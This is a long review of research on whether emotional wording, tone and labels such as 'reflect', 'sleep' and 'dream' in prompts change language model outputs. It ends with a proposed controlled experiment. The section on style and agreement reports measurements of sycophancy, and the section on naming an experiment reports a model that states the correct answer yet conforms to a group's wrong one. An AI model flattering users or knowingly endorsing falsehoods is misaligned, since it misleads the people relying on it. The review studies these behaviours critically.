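The best-known emotional appeals come from a method called EmotionPrompt. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career," and added them to the ends of prompts. They tested six models, including GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple Instruction Induction tasks and 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, and reported relative gains of 8 percent on the first set and 115 percent on the second. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who looked for a direction for metaphor.)

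Both figures match the gains from the best sentences, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The typical sentence did much less. These scores are averages over the six models, and on BIG-Bench 0 means guessing and 100 means the level of a human expert:

| Tasks | No added sentence | Average of the eleven | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
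| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115 percent is the average of a 17 percent gain in the second row and a 213 percent gain in the third. The third-row gain is so large because the models started barely better than guessing. With human-written prompts, the average sentence added less than half a point on either set, and it lowered GPT-4's score on Instruction Induction from 80.75 to 78.96.

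Some of the sentences are also hardly emotional, such as one that asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The most effective one on BIG-Bench combined an appeal about the user's career with requests for a confidence score and the main reasons behind the answer. Asking for reasons is neutral and might help by itself, so this result doesn't show that the appeal had any effect.

Li and colleagues also measured truthfulness. When the prompt asked Vicuna-13B, a small open model, whether it was sure of its final answer, the share of truthful answers rose from 77 to 100 percent, but the share of informative answers fell from 32 percent to zero. The truthfulness figure is misleading on its own because a model can avoid falsehoods by giving no information.

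### Courtesy, orders and insults

Two studies from late 2025 seem to contradict each other about rudeness. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran each version ten times.

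| Tone | Average accuracy | Right answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 40.4 |
| Polite | 81.4% | 40.7 |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 41.1 |
| Rude | 82.8% | 41.4 |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 42.4 |

The four-point difference between the extremes amounts to two of the 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar report that the difference is highly significant, but their test compared ten runs with ten other runs of the same questions. GPT-4o's scores barely changed between runs, and every very polite run had 40 or 41 right answers. Repeating the test is like polling the same 50 voters ten times. It shows that the difference would probably recur on these 50 questions, but not that it would appear on 50 others. If tone had no general effect and the answers to two questions happened to change, both changes would favour the same tone half the time.

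Every prompt, even the rudest, contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple choice question," so the experiment compared adding more courtesy to a polite request with adding an insult to it.

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using the same "poor creature" insult and a very similar opening instruction. They compared very rude wording with neutral wording and with very polite wording, for a total of 36 comparisons. Results were worse with the very rude wording in 27 comparisons, better in 5 and the same in 4.

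This is weaker evidence against rudeness than it looks, because each very rude score appears in two of the comparisons. Only 3 of the 36 differences were statistically significant, and we would expect about two by chance if tone had no effect. The largest was 3.2 points, for Llama on philosophy.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the effects fade when they pool the subjects into sciences and humanities. The differences get smaller, but 3 of the 12 pooled comparisons are significant, a larger share than before pooling, and in all three the model scored lower with the insult. The largest pooled difference is 1.9 points, for Llama on the humanities. So insults may well lower some models' scores by a point or two, which few users would notice.

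The disagreement is less puzzling if the same tone helps on some questions and hurts on others. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions, 100 times each. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another.

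Across all the questions, these swings mostly cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues counted the questions that a model got right in most runs. GPT-4o mini did about six points better with "please", while GPT-4o did about four points better with the order, and only the first difference was significant. Because results on single questions swing this much, the result of a 50-question test can easily depend on which questions the researchers chose.

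Removing a sentence that specified the answer format affected both models more clearly than switching between "please" and "I order you". Without the formatting sentence, the share of questions that a model got right in all 100 runs fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4o mini. The difference between "please" and "I order you" on the same measure was less than 2 points for either model.

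### A user who is furious, thrilled or afraid

Users also mention their own feelings, which need not imply that the model has any. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. An angry user might begin, "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" Everything after that sentence stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of adding it well, but there was no control sentence without emotion.

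Most of the effects were small. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the added sentence changed accuracy by less than half a point on three of the four models tested and by at most 1.8 points on the fourth. Saying "I am extremely sad" instead of "I am sad" also barely changed answers to medical questions. The effects varied more on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations, plausibly because its questions also involve feelings, but no emotion was consistently best.

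Rewriting the mathematics problems themselves in an emotional style did more harm, lowering accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points depending on the model and the emotion, with the largest drops for surprise. But the emotion may not have caused these drops, because a rewrite can also make a problem harder to follow or accidentally change a detail. A developer who reworded a whole clean-up prompt around "dreaming" could obscure or change its instructions in the same way.

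Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to pick the most helpful of the six emotions for each question. On all five benchmarks they used for this test, it matched or beat the average score from using one emotion for every question. They take this as evidence that emotional wording carries a usable signal. That may be true, but if almost any added sentence helps on some questions and hurts on others, a network choosing among six neutral sentences might do as well.

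### Style and agreement

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 answers from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts came in five degrees of politeness and followed a polite conversation, a rude one or none. The researchers scored each answer by averaging eight automatic measures, including readability, conciseness and the similarity of neighbouring sentences. None of the eight checks whether the answer is true, so a false but well-written answer could score well.

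Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improve quality by up to 11 percent. The closest match in their results is Llama's English score, which was 0.578 after a rude conversation and 0.639 after a polite one, but that difference comes from the tone of the earlier conversation rather than the tone of the prompt. Among prompt tones, plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement" did best in English, averaging 0.63 over the five models, against 0.60 for friendly requests. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with blunt, challenging prompts. In Hindi, no style scored highest for more than two models.

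The researchers suggest that the models have learned each language's social norms, but the scores are poor evidence for this. The readability formula and the grammar checker both come from work on English and may not score Spanish or Hindi answers accurately.

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity to prompts for GPT-4o mini. Accuracy on factual questions changed by at most two percentage points, rising from 91 to 93 percent with encouragement written by people. Anger changed it by about a tenth of a point.

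They then tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o mini gave feedback on arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, with and without the emotional addition, and then judged which response was more positive. With encouragement written by the model, the response to the emotional version was judged more positive in 73 percent of the mathematics comparisons. With expressions of insecurity, also written by the model, the figure was 27 percent. Encouragement written by people had no such effect, with figures of 48 percent on mathematics and 39 percent on poems.

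Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions increase sycophancy, but a warm reply can still point out the user's mistake. Their accuracy test may be a better measure of sycophancy. At least some of its questions include a wrong guess from the user, such as that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. If encouragement made the model give in to users, accuracy should have fallen on such questions, but overall accuracy rose slightly. Both results are tentative because the same model wrote most of the additions, answered the prompts and judged the answers, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

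### Praise, blame and anger

The experiments so far mostly used a single prompt, but in real conversations people often react to a first answer and ask for a better one. To study this, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, had people use GPT-4o to write a company's public statement about an unsafe toy. After the first draft, participants asked twice for improvements. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise the model and encourage it to feel proud, to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, to express anger, or to stay neutral. Four raters, who didn't know which group a conversation came from, scored how much the statement improved, from 1 (no improvement) to 5 (substantial improvement).

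| Tone | Average improvement | Standard deviation | Difference from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | 1.24 | |
| Blame | 3.32 | 1.54 | +0.48 (not significant) |
| Anger | 3.53 | 1.37 | +0.69 |
| Praise | 3.70 | 1.28 | +0.86 |

These effects are larger than those in the accuracy experiments. The gain from praise is about two thirds of a standard deviation, and the gain from anger is about half of one. In an analysis of 131 participants, tone accounted for roughly 9 percent of the variation in the ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.09).

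The study measured rated improvement, not correctness or the quality of the final statement. A draft that starts out worse has more room to improve, and a bolder rewrite may look like a bigger improvement. Participants also wrote their own messages, so the groups probably differed in more than emotion. Someone who praises a draft may mention which parts to keep, and someone who is angry may explain what is wrong with it. Bernays and colleagues adjusted for message length, but that doesn't remove differences in what participants asked for. To test the effect of emotion alone, a researcher could use the same request for specific changes in every message and add only "You should be proud of this draft" or "You should be ashamed of this draft".

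Praise and anger both helped. If kind treatment improved the model's work, anger should have made its revisions worse. Perhaps any strong reaction makes a substantial rewrite more likely.

The participants then asked the model whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy the business. This part of the experiment supports no conclusion about the model's ethics. According to the paper's abstract, anger made the model put less weight on corporate interests and blame made it put more on the public interest, but the detailed results link anger to less weight on the public interest and blame to less weight on corporate interests. Neither overall test was significant. The blame group's average of 1.08 and standard deviation of 0.99 also can't both occur on the stated scale of 1 to 5, so GPT-4o, which scored these answers, presumably gave some zeros.

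In the last task, participants wrote an email to a subordinate who had forgotten a safety test, and two raters scored its negative emotion from 1 to 5. Emails from those who had blamed the model averaged 2.21, compared with 1.38 for those who had praised it. Scolding a chatbot may therefore make people harsher with one another for a while, or praising one may make them gentler.

### What an anxiety score means

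Psychologists often measure a person's anxiety by asking how well statements such as "I am tense" describe them. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave an anxiety questionnaire to twelve models. Six answered consistently, with scores comparable to people's. Prompts designed to induce anxiety raised the scores. They also increased biases such as racism and ageism on a separate test, and more anxious text increased them more.

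Two years later, *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reported that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's score and that mindfulness exercises in the prompt then lowered it, though not to its original level. The researchers suggest that managing a model's "emotional states" (their quotation marks) could make the model safer to use in mental health care.

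The score shows that after a distressing story the model is more likely to choose the answers an anxious person would choose, which is unsurprising in a program trained to continue human writing. The score could also be a useful warning sign if it predicted other behaviour, and the increase in bias suggests that it might.

However, the story could change the questionnaire answers and the biased answers separately, without an anxiety-like state linking them. Researchers could test for a link by checking whether, among equally distressing texts, those that raise the questionnaire score most also raise bias most. They could also use the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude, which don't rely on the model's answers about itself. Crediting the relaxation exercises also requires comparing them with equally long passages about something dull, since any later text may weaken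 the story's influence.

An anxiety questionnaire has meaning for people because psychologists have compared its scores with diagnoses, behaviour and bodily signs. A model's score does not automatically have the same meaning, even if it is similar to a person's. Neither the score nor an emotion vector can show that the model feels anything. When the University of Zurich announced the GPT-4 results, it left open whether they extend to other models, other languages and longer conversations.

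### Prompts that bring out talk of feelings

Researchers can ask a model to describe itself in human terms through a questionnaire or through less formal prompts. For *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), Karami, Lutz and colleagues wrote 100 prompts to draw out humanlike language and sent them to four older OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Some prompts asked directly about inner life, such as "Have you ever felt overwhelmed by someone else's emotional pain?" Others asked indirectly, for example about the kinds of problems the model finds most engaging. A third kind set up a role, such as a child on Christmas morning who has just seen the perfect gift.

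In preliminary tests, direct questions often produced a disclaimer that the model has no feelings. Role-play was particularly effective at avoiding these disclaimers and produced more humanlike language. Technical questions mostly led to statements about the model's limits, and emotional ones to sympathy. This fits the idea that a prompt makes some characters more likely than others. But a model that describes a child's joy when prompted to is following an instruction, so the description reveals nothing about the model itself.

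Karami and colleagues do not report how often each kind of prompt produced humanlike language, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also define humanlike language very broadly. Their scheme of 17 behaviours, based partly on 2,000 logged ChatGPT responses, counts "I see" as a sign of having a body. It counts "As an AI language model, I can understand that" as self-reference, and a refusal beginning "As an AI language model" as a claim to autonomy. A disclaimer that the model is not human can therefore raise its count of humanlike behaviours. Counting explicit claims to have feelings separately from ordinary politeness and disclaimers would give a clearer comparison between prompts.

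## Telling a model to think, reflect, sleep or dream

A developer can delete "please" or "You are an expert" from a prompt without changing the task. Operation labels such as "reflect" and "sleep" are harder to test because they usually come with a procedure. An agent that "reflects" makes an extra call to the model and saves the result. An agent that "sleeps" does some of its work before the user asks anything. If such an agent does better, the procedure is the obvious explanation. To show that the word itself helped, a researcher needs a minimal pair, two versions of the agent that follow the same procedure and differ only in the word.

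The word also has to reach the model, but many labels appear only in documentation, paper titles or code.

### "Think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems. On one set of problems, the accuracy of a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. The sentence worked by getting the model to write out intermediate results, which then became part of the text from which it computed the answer. Without the sentence, the model tended to give a number straight away.

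Kojima and colleagues also tried other sentences on the same problems:

| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's be realistic and think step by step." | 70.8% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |

The prompt "First," contains no mental word but did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because a text that begins with "First" has to continue with a step. "Let's think" did much worse. The neutral request to split the problem into steps scored 6.5 points below "Let's think step by step", but one of the other sentences containing "think" scored about as low. The mental word seems to have mattered much less than the request for steps.

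"Take a deep breath" has a similar history. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had language models write instructions, tested them on school mathematics problems, and asked for better ones. The highest-scoring instruction for Google's PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", with 80.2 percent, against 71.8 percent for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0 percent for no instruction. "Break this down", which doesn't mention breathing, scored 79.9 percent in the same experiment, though journalists enjoyed the idea of a program that calms down by breathing.

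In the same experiment, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4 percent, more than 20 points below a sentence that means nearly the same thing. So a researcher who tests a label such as "dream" by comparing one sentence that contains it with one neutral sentence could easily find a large difference that the word didn't cause.

Reasoning models have since made "think step by step" mostly unnecessary. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, companies rewarded models for correct answers, which trained them to write out long reasoning before they reply, even when the prompt doesn't mention thinking. OpenAI advised developers to leave the phrase out of prompts for these models. Meincke and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding it improved reasoning models' accuracy little or not at all and made them slower.

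A mental word can also affect a model's answer through ordinary software. In 2025, Claude Code looked for the phrases "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" in a user's message and gave the model a larger reasoning allowance for each. "Ultrathink" could therefore change an answer, but McDermott's "G0034" could have had the same effect if Anthropic had programmed Claude Code to look for it instead.

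### Reflection and outside feedback

"Reflection" is the usual name for having a model criticise its own work. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) turned this into a loop in *Reflexion*. An "actor" attempts a task, and an "evaluator", which can be a language model, a set of tests or a simple rule, scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a "self-reflection" model reads the record of the attempt and its score, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The program puts this account into the prompt for the next attempt. It usually keeps only the last one to three accounts, and the model's weights don't change.

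The researchers tested the loop on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by typing commands, for example to find a spatula in a drawer. Under the researchers' rule, an attempt was going badly if the agent had repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. Both agents then started again, but the reflecting agent first wrote its account. Over 12 rounds the reflecting agent completed 130 of the tasks. The comparison agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

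Both agents could retry, so extra attempts don't explain the gap. But the comparison agent began each attempt with no record of the last one, and perhaps any record would have helped. A smaller experiment addresses this with 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. One version of the agent received its previous attempt, and another received the attempt plus a written reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. This is the best evidence in the study that writing the critique helps. It doesn't show that the word "reflect" matters, because a prompt asking for "a list of the errors in this attempt" might have produced the same critique.

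In that experiment, a program checked each answer against the answer key and told the agent whether it was right. The agent didn't see the correct answer, but it stopped once its answer was marked right, so it never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Jie Huang and colleagues removed this help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-4 initially answered 95.5 percent of school mathematics problems correctly. When the researchers asked it to find problems with its answers and improve them, accuracy fell to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. When they used the answer key to prevent changes to correct answers, accuracy rose to 97.5 percent.

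Huang and colleagues' instruction used the neutral word "review", and self-review still made the answers worse. A request to find problems implies that there are some, and a model with no new information has little basis for deciding which answers to change. Self-review has become more useful since that 2023 result because developers improved the training and the feedback, not the wording of the instruction. Reasoning models often go back over their own steps because their training rewarded correct final answers, and a programming agent can run its code and read the error message.

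### Sleep before the question arrives

Two research groups have used "sleep" for quite different procedures. For Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, it is the time when a model would otherwise be idle. Users often ask several questions about something the model already has, such as a long document or a collection of code. Lin and colleagues call this material the context, c, and the question q. Normally the model receives both at once and works out an answer a with a computing budget B:

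T_B(q, c) → a

With sleep-time compute, the model works on the context beforehand. It draws inferences that might be useful later and rewrites the context as c′. When the question comes, the model uses the rewritten version and a much smaller budget b:

S(c) → c′, then T_b(q, c′) → a

To test this, the researchers split mathematics problems into a context and a final question. Working on the context in advance let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation after the question arrived. More work in advance raised accuracy further, by up to 13 percent on one set of problems and 18 percent on another. The benefit was larger when the question was easy to predict from the context. On the easier set, models with the largest computation budgets did slightly better without the advance work, perhaps because the rewritten context contained inferences that the question didn't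 need.

The savings depend on reusing the work. Lin and colleagues assume that computation while a user is waiting costs ten times as much as computation in advance. Suppose that an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens, at a cost of 10,000 units. If the model spends 5,000 cheap tokens in advance and then needs only 200 per answer, a single question costs 7,000 units. Ten questions cost 25,000 instead of 100,000. (These token counts are invented. In the experiment, asking ten questions about each context reduced the average cost per question by up to 2.5 times, compared with asking one.)

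This explanation doesn't depend on the idea of sleep. Lin and colleagues also compare the method to pre-fetching, in which an operating system loads data before a program requests it. Their experiments compare doing the work in advance with not doing it, so the results would support the method equally well if it were called "pre-fetching".

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses "sleep" to mean a training phase that changes the model's weights. In the first stage, "memory consolidation", the program activates unused parameters and trains the enlarged network to imitate the smaller one, so that recent knowledge moves into parts of the network that change more slowly. In the second, "dreaming", the program uses reinforcement learning to train the model on artificial data that the model has generated (its "dreams").

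An engineer who hears that a model "sleeps" can't tell from the word whether its weights change. Sleep-time compute rewrites only the context, so deleting the rewritten context restores the original model, whereas the sleep described by Behrouz and colleagues changes the model's weights. The label also has little chance to affect their consolidation stage, because imitation training adjusts weights to match another network's outputs and would produce the same weights if the stage were called "scheduled retraining".

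### Auto-Dreamer

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to the memory consolidation that Anthropic calls dreaming. After each session, a "writer" model adds notes to an agent's memory without looking at the older ones. This is quick, but it produces duplicates, contradictions and overly specific rules. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model, the consolidator, takes the new notes and any old ones that the agent has recently used. It can search the memory, read the notes and look up the original record of a session. It then writes a new set of notes, and the program replaces the old set with it. Anything the consolidator doesn't write again is lost.

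In one case, the writer's notes listed both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal. The consolidator replaced such claims with advice to compare the lifespans of the available animals. The agent had followed a wrong entry in the old notes and repeated an invalid command 16 times, but it finished in three steps with the new notes.

Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on how well an agent performed with the new notes. It also depended on how much performance fell when the program hid some of them at random, which discourages redundant notes. The researchers trained it only in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and also tested it in ALFWorld and on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites:

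| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Reflexion | 29.6% | 49.2% | 46.4% |
| Best rival system | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Auto-Dreamer, consolidator untrained | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
| Auto-Dreamer, consolidator trained | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

The trained system clearly did best in ScienceWorld, where it also used about a twelfth as much memory as the best competing system. On WebArena, its lead is too small to mean much with only 117 tasks. Reflexion helped a great deal in ALFWorld and hardly at all in ScienceWorld, so the benefit of even a fixed procedure depends on the task.

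Despite the system's name, the word "dream" doesn't appear in any of the prompts that Ye and colleagues publish for its three models. (They removed a few phrases that they say had contributed nothing to performance.) The consolidator's prompt begins, "You are a Memory Bank Synthesizer", followed by instructions to survey the notes broadly, resolve disagreements and cite the source of every new entry. The prompt assigns a role, but most of it describes the procedure. Auto-Dreamer's results are therefore evidence for consolidating notes, but not that the word "dream" helps a model do it.

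In another comparison in the table, the procedure and instructions stayed the same, and training the consolidator raised the ScienceWorld score from 31.4 to 41.1 percent. After training, however, the agent did worse on ALFWorld tasks that required it to examine an object under a lamp. The trained consolidator tended to replace the locations of particular objects with general advice about examining things, and in one example the agent then kept searching the wrong desk. The model never read the word "dream", so the word can't explain this vagueness, though someone who knew only the system's name might attribute it to a dreamlike state.

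### Anthropic's dreaming feature

Anthropic's dreaming job works on similar material. A developer supplies an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and chooses which Claude model to use. The software copies the store, then Claude reads the notes and transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest values and adds patterns it finds across sessions. The original store remains unchanged, so the developer can compare the two versions and discard the new one. The job takes from minutes to a few hours, and Anthropic charges the model's ordinary rates.

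Developers can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. Anthropic says general guidance works, but an instruction to change a particular sentence usually has no effect because the job rewrites the whole store. Developers can also watch what Claude reads and writes while the job runs, and read the transcript afterwards. These details are far more useful than the word "dreaming" to someone deciding whether to rely on the feature.

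The best-known figure for the feature comes from Harvey, a legal software company. According to Anthropic's launch post, Harvey's agents remembered workarounds for file types and tools, and completion rates "went up ~6x in their tests". Anthropic doesn't give the baseline, but a completion rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the agents must have been completing at most about one task in six before. Agents that kept failing on the same file types would gain a lot from a note about the workaround.

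Harvey's figure presumably compares agents that had dreaming with agents that didn't, so it may be good evidence that the procedure helps. To test whether the name has an effect, Harvey would have needed to run the same job twice, with "dream" in one prompt and a neutral word in the other.

Such a test may not be possible with this feature, because Anthropic's documentation doesn't give the job's built-in prompt. The word "dream" appears in the commands that developers use, but software can handle those commands without showing them to Claude. Anthropic also changed "reflect" to "review" in its documentation between June and November 2026, but Claude may not have seen that change, and it wouldn't have affected the job unless the built-in prompt changed too.

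Claude Code is a better candidate because the word "dream" does reach the model there, along with a technical synonym and a good deal of practical instruction. The developer blog mejba.me quotes the same "dream" prompt as claudefa.st. Neither is an Anthropic source, and one may have copied the other, though Piebald's list supports them. The claudefa.st version is titled "Dream: Memory Consolidation" and asks for "durable, well-organized memories". In its last phase, the job updates the index of the notes, removes links to files that no longer exist and keeps the index under 200 lines, because the program loads no more than that at startup.

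Other systems differ in the same way:

| System | What the label refers to | Does the label reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dreamer | Rewriting notes from several sessions | No, according to the published prompts |
| Anthropic's dreaming job | Rewriting a memory store | The documentation doesn't say |
| Claude Code's "auto dream" | Tidying memory files | Yes, according to unofficial copies |
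| ReMIND's "dream" module | Generating ideas with more randomness | No |

*ReMIND* (Sato, 2026) describes a system for generating ideas that has a "wake" module and a "dream" module. Both get the same neutral prompts, such as a request for a new idea about the relationship between the periodic table and tarot. The modules differ in temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely words. The wake module runs at zero and the dream module at up to 10. When both modules use the same language model, any extra novelty in the "dreams" must come from the difference in temperature.

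A label in the code can end up in a prompt. If a model calls a tool named "dream", or saves its notes in a folder of that name, the word will be in its input even if the instructions never use it. To find out whether a label matters, a developer should search the full text the model receives, including tool names and file paths.

### When naming an experiment changes the result

The closest evidence that a label in a prompt can have a large effect comes from classic psychology experiments run on language models. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran these experiments with and without naming them in the prompt. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give the same obviously wrong answer to a question about line lengths, and the real participant goes along with them roughly a third of the time. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer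 before the model replied. One prompt described a group task, and the other told the model it was participating in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment.

Bose also made a version of the task with strings of symbols in place of lines, so that a model couldn't simply repeat a familiar example. The table shows how often each model followed the group:

| Model | Task | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
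|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 0.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is very large. The model conformed more than twice as often as people do. In its conforming replies, it stated the correct answer and then went with the group, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. It seems to have acted out the lesson of the experiment instead of reproducing how human participants behave.

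Bose tried four other experiments on gpt-oss-120B alone. Naming the study produced a strong framing effect, the tendency to prefer a certain outcome when a question describes it as a gain but not when it describes the same outcome as a loss. In the textbook version, the model chose the certain outcome 99.4 percent of the time for gains and 37.5 percent for losses. Without the name, it nearly always chose the certain outcome for both.

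Naming the study hardly affected anchoring, the tendency for an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and mostly copied it when the question was about something invented. The sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, did not appear under any wording. In a test of favouritism between arbitrary groups, naming the study mainly changed how often the model refused. Refusals rose from 14.4 to 23.8 percent when the groups were based on taste in paintings, but fell from 19.4 to 10.0 percent when they were based on a coin toss.

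These results are strong evidence that a label can matter even when the task stays the same, but they don't easily extend to "dream". The label "Asch conformity experiment" is close to an instruction, because it contains the word "conformity" and thousands of textbooks describe what the participants do. "Dream" suggests a mood and some kinds of content, but not how to handle two contradictory notes about a database.

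Bose hasn't yet tried a wrong label, such as telling the model that the line task is a study of anchoring. If the model still followed the group, mentioning a psychology experiment might be enough to make it do so. If it stopped, the specific name would matter. A wrong label would also be more like "dreaming", which describes merging duplicate notes rather poorly. Testing one could show whether a model follows the description or the label when the two conflict.

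### A prompt about a "dream state"

In *Dreaming Is Not a Bug*, Cheung (2026) put "dream" in a prompt and measured the result. Cheung used eight variants of each of 40 open-ended questions and counted how many words in the answers came from a list of 20 poetic words, including "river", "shadow" and "labyrinth".

| Condition | Temperature | Poetic words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.7 | 2.71% |
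| More randomness only | 1.5 | 2.18% |
| More randomness and the "dream" prompt | 1.5 | 8.55% |

Raising the temperature alone didn't make the answers more poetic, so the prompt must account for the increase. But besides stating that the model is in "an offline dream state", the prompt includes the instructions "Embrace surrealism and poetic language. Think like a poet." A model that then writes more poetically is following those instructions, but Cheung credits the statement about the dream state with making the model commit to a poetic style.

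Two more conditions would have tested this claim, one with only the sentence about the dream state and one with only the request for poetry. Without them, the word "dream" might account for all of the increase, some of it or none. The experiment also measured only style so, as Cheung acknowledges, it doesn't show whether the "dream" prompt improves reasoning. Nor did the task include notes to preserve, so the experiment can't show whether a model consolidating notes would begin to invent entries.

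A limited search of papers since June 2025 found no experiment that replaces "dream" or "sleep" with a neutral word and keeps the procedure the same. "Reflect" has been common in prompts for longer, so somebody may have tested it, but none of the experiments above does. Two of the prompts that Ye and colleagues reprint come close to such a test. Both are from ReasoningBank, one of the rival memory systems. One has the model "think" about why an attempt succeeded, and the other has it "reflect and think" about why an attempt failed. Because the two prompts always receive different kinds of attempt, comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of "reflect".

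### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would vary the word and the procedure separately. In its simplest form, it has four prompts:

| Procedure | "Dream" wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Short request | "Perform a dream over these notes." | "Perform an update of these notes." |
| Full instructions | The same sentence, then the rules | The same sentence, then the rules |

The rules would be the same in both columns: merge duplicates, keep the latest value where sessions disagree, and add nothing that the sessions don't support. Comparing the columns would show the effect of the word, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the instructions. If "dream" changes the results with the short request but not with the rules, developers who write detailed prompts have little reason to worry about the word. Adding a group with no consolidation would show how much consolidation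 helps.

Each cell needs several paraphrases because near-synonyms differed so much in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The analysis should then compare "dream" sentences as a group with neutral sentences as a group. Two more labels would help to interpret any difference. "Spring clean" is a metaphor with no mental content, and "G0034" is not a metaphor. If "dream" and "spring clean" had the same effect, the cause would probably be figurative language in general. If "G0034" also had that effect, an unfamiliar name might be enough to produce it.

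The researcher would need at least three measures, because a label could improve one and harm another:

- **Recall.** Plant known facts in the sessions, including some that later sessions correct. Then ask questions that an agent can answer only from the consolidated notes.
- **Invented content.** Count the entries that no session supports. Ye and colleagues' rule that every entry must cite its sources would make this easier to check.
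- **Style.** Measure length, emotional language and vividness, with a larger vocabulary than Cheung's 20 words.

Whoever grades the notes shouldn't see which prompt produced them. If the notes contain the word "dream", the researcher should remove it before grading, since a judge model might rate them as more creative because of that word.

Ye and colleagues have already built most of the setup for such a test. In one of their experiments, every method started from the same set of notes. Methods with a consolidation step ran it once, and an agent then used the resulting notes on new tasks. A researcher could repeat this experiment with "Memory Bank Synthesizer" in some prompts and a dream label in others. The untrained consolidator would be the best choice, because the trained one was trained with the original wording and might do worse with any change.

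The sample would have to be large. Suppose that agents answer 76 percent of questions correctly with neutral notes and 79 percent with "dream" notes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs the following number of independent questions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.76 × 0.24 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 0.03² ≈ 3,030

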